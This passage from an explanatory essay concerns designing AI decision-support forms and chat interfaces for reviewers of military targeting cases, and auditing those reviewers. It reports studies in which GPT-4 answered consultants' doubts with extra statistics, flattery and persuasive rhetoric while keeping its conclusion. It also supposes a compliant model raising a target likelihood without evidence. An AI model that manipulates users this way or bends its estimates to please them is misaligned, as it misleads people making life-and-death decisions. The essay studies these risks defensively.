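A system can let people examine the model's reasoning in parts instead of controlling the order in which they read it. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) presents a system that divides the reasoning into parts such as purpose, assumptions, points of view, inferences and implications, each of which the user can edit. The system assesses the parts against standards such as clarity, logic and fairness. It also finds passages that bear on each claim, labels them supporting, neutral or contradictory, and explains the link in a note.

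Thirteen people used Criticality for one decision based on documents and ChatGPT 5 Pro for another, and wrote a rationale each time. They often preferred Criticality and found its reasoning easier to steer and repair. Raters who did not know which system each person had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better.

This is an encouraging pilot with 13 participants. The raters assessed how well participants justified their choices, but a wrong choice can still be well justified. Criticality differed from the chatbot in structure, editing and evidence links, so the study can't show which of these helped.

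In interviews held before the system was built, four of five professionals preferred direct suggestions for action to open questions, and one of the four called the questions "vague". A prompt such as "Have you considered alternatives?" may therefore irritate reviewers more than it helps them. A suggestion such as "Compare the trucks with normal deliveries to a warehouse" gives them a specific task. One of the five also wanted citations to lead to the exact table and data point, a need that the grid's passage column serves.

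Editing carries a risk in targeting that it doesn't carry in business planning. A reviewer who wants to accept Building A could delete the assumption that the informant went inside, and the case would look stronger to the next reader. The software should keep the model's original text and show each edit with its author's name.

### When the reviewer questions the model

A reviewer with doubts may prefer to ask the model about them. Walsh's article for MIT Sloan, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes what happened when 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this in a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

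When the consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 first gave more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it kept the conclusion but added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. After further questions, it used a wider mix of logical argument, friendly rapport and claims to credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the replies included large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested.

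Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of participants as 244 consultants, while Walsh gives 72, who may be those among the 244 who tried to check the output. Downes, writing on his own website, objects that the researchers studied the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that their business case may have had no correct answer, in which case a model that defended its answer was not necessarily defending an error. As Walsh describes it, the study also observed conversations without assigning some people to push back and others to refrain, so longer conversations may simply contain more rhetoric of every kind.

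Current models may behave differently, but a reviewer convinced that Building A is an ammunition store could get a more compliant model to raise the likelihood from 75% to 90% without adding any evidence.

### A template with a chat window attached

A fixed template gives little protection if the reviewer can also question the model in a chat window and get free prose back. For example, a reviewer might ask what evidence there is that the informant was inside, and the model might reply that the detail about the back wall strongly suggests first-hand access. That sentence has no row in the grid and no credibility rating. The form still reads "Confidence: low", but the reviewer decides right after reading an argument for trusting the informant.

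The wording of a question can also change the role the model is given. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers and identified 17 roles that people give to language models in decision-making. Its tests on clinical cases showed that the choice of role can change the output and the resulting decision. In a chat window, one reviewer might ask the model to explain Building A and another might ask it to criticise the case, so they would judge the same building on different material.

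The software could preserve the template in the chat by allowing only three kinds of reply: a quoted passage from a source, a proposed change to a field with the row that justifies it, or a new entry under "gaps". A question about the informant's access would produce "Nothing in the report shows whether the informant entered the building", followed by a new gap. Buttons for common requests, such as "show the case for a warehouse", would remove most of the need for free conversation.

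Staff can test this before the system enters service by objecting to the 75% several times, then praising it several times, without offering new information. The likelihood should stay the same. If they then supply a photograph of families at the door, it should fall.

Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral and academic language, and running a second model that criticises the first. Neutral language may only make a weak argument sound more scholarly. A second model could help, because the danger in a chat is an added claim, and Fox and colleagues found that model checkers detect added facts much better than missing ones. Opening the informant's report is still safer, since the report doesn't change when the reviewer disputes it.

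### The completed form as a record

After a mistake, a stored template can show investigators what the reviewer saw, including whether the screen gave the date of a building's military classification, rated confidence as low, or listed civilian use as unchecked. The record must therefore preserve the version the reviewer saw, the order of the fields, any hidden text the reviewer opened, their first judgement and the whole chat. A form that the software regenerates later from updated data would not be reliable evidence of what the reviewer saw.

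The same form can make a hurried approval look careful. The model fills in every field before the reviewer sees it, so the document is identical whether the reviewer approves the recommendation after four seconds or twenty minutes, and only a log of what the reviewer did can show the difference.

| Logged measure | What it can reveal | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the case | A decision too fast for anyone to have read the form | Leave the page open |
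| Sources opened, and time on each | Whether the deciding passage was ever on screen | Click every link and wait |
| First judgement and final decision | Whether the reviewer had a view, and what changed it | Enter 50% every time |
| Written reason for accepting | Whether the reviewer identified the weak point | Paste the same sentence, or copy the rationale |
| Share of cases rejected | A reviewer who accepts everything | Reject a few easy cases |
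| Decisions on planted faulty cases | Whether the reviewer catches known errors | Learn to recognise them, or warn colleagues |

Reading times and click logs are more reliable evidence that a reviewer neglected a report than that they considered it carefully. At four words a second, a 300-word report takes 75 seconds to read. A log that shows it open for six seconds is strong evidence that the reviewer did not read it, but 75 seconds on screen may only mean that the reviewer left it open. The measures are harder to fake in combination. If a reviewer opened the informant's report for a minute, lowered their estimate from 75% to 60% and wrote "no date for the visit", inventing that consistent record would take almost as much effort as producing it honestly.

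The staff could test the result directly by planting an old case with a known fault, such as two rows copied from one source, and seeing whether the reviewer accepts it. A reviewer who rejected all of 20 planted cases could still be missing up to 14% of such faults, at the usual 95% confidence level. The software must withdraw each planted case as soon as the reviewer decides, because a false target that reached the real list could get people killed.

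Any of these measures will become less useful if a reviewer's promotion depends on it. A second reviewer could instead judge a random sample of cases using only the sources, without seeing the first reviewer's decision. If the two often disagreed, staff would know which cases need a closer look, whatever the click counts were.

People reading a log can also blame the wrong person. If a commander's schedule allows 14 seconds per case, a record of 14-second approvals will look like one reviewer's carelessness. The log should therefore include how many cases were waiting, how much time the schedule allowed for each, and who set the schedule.
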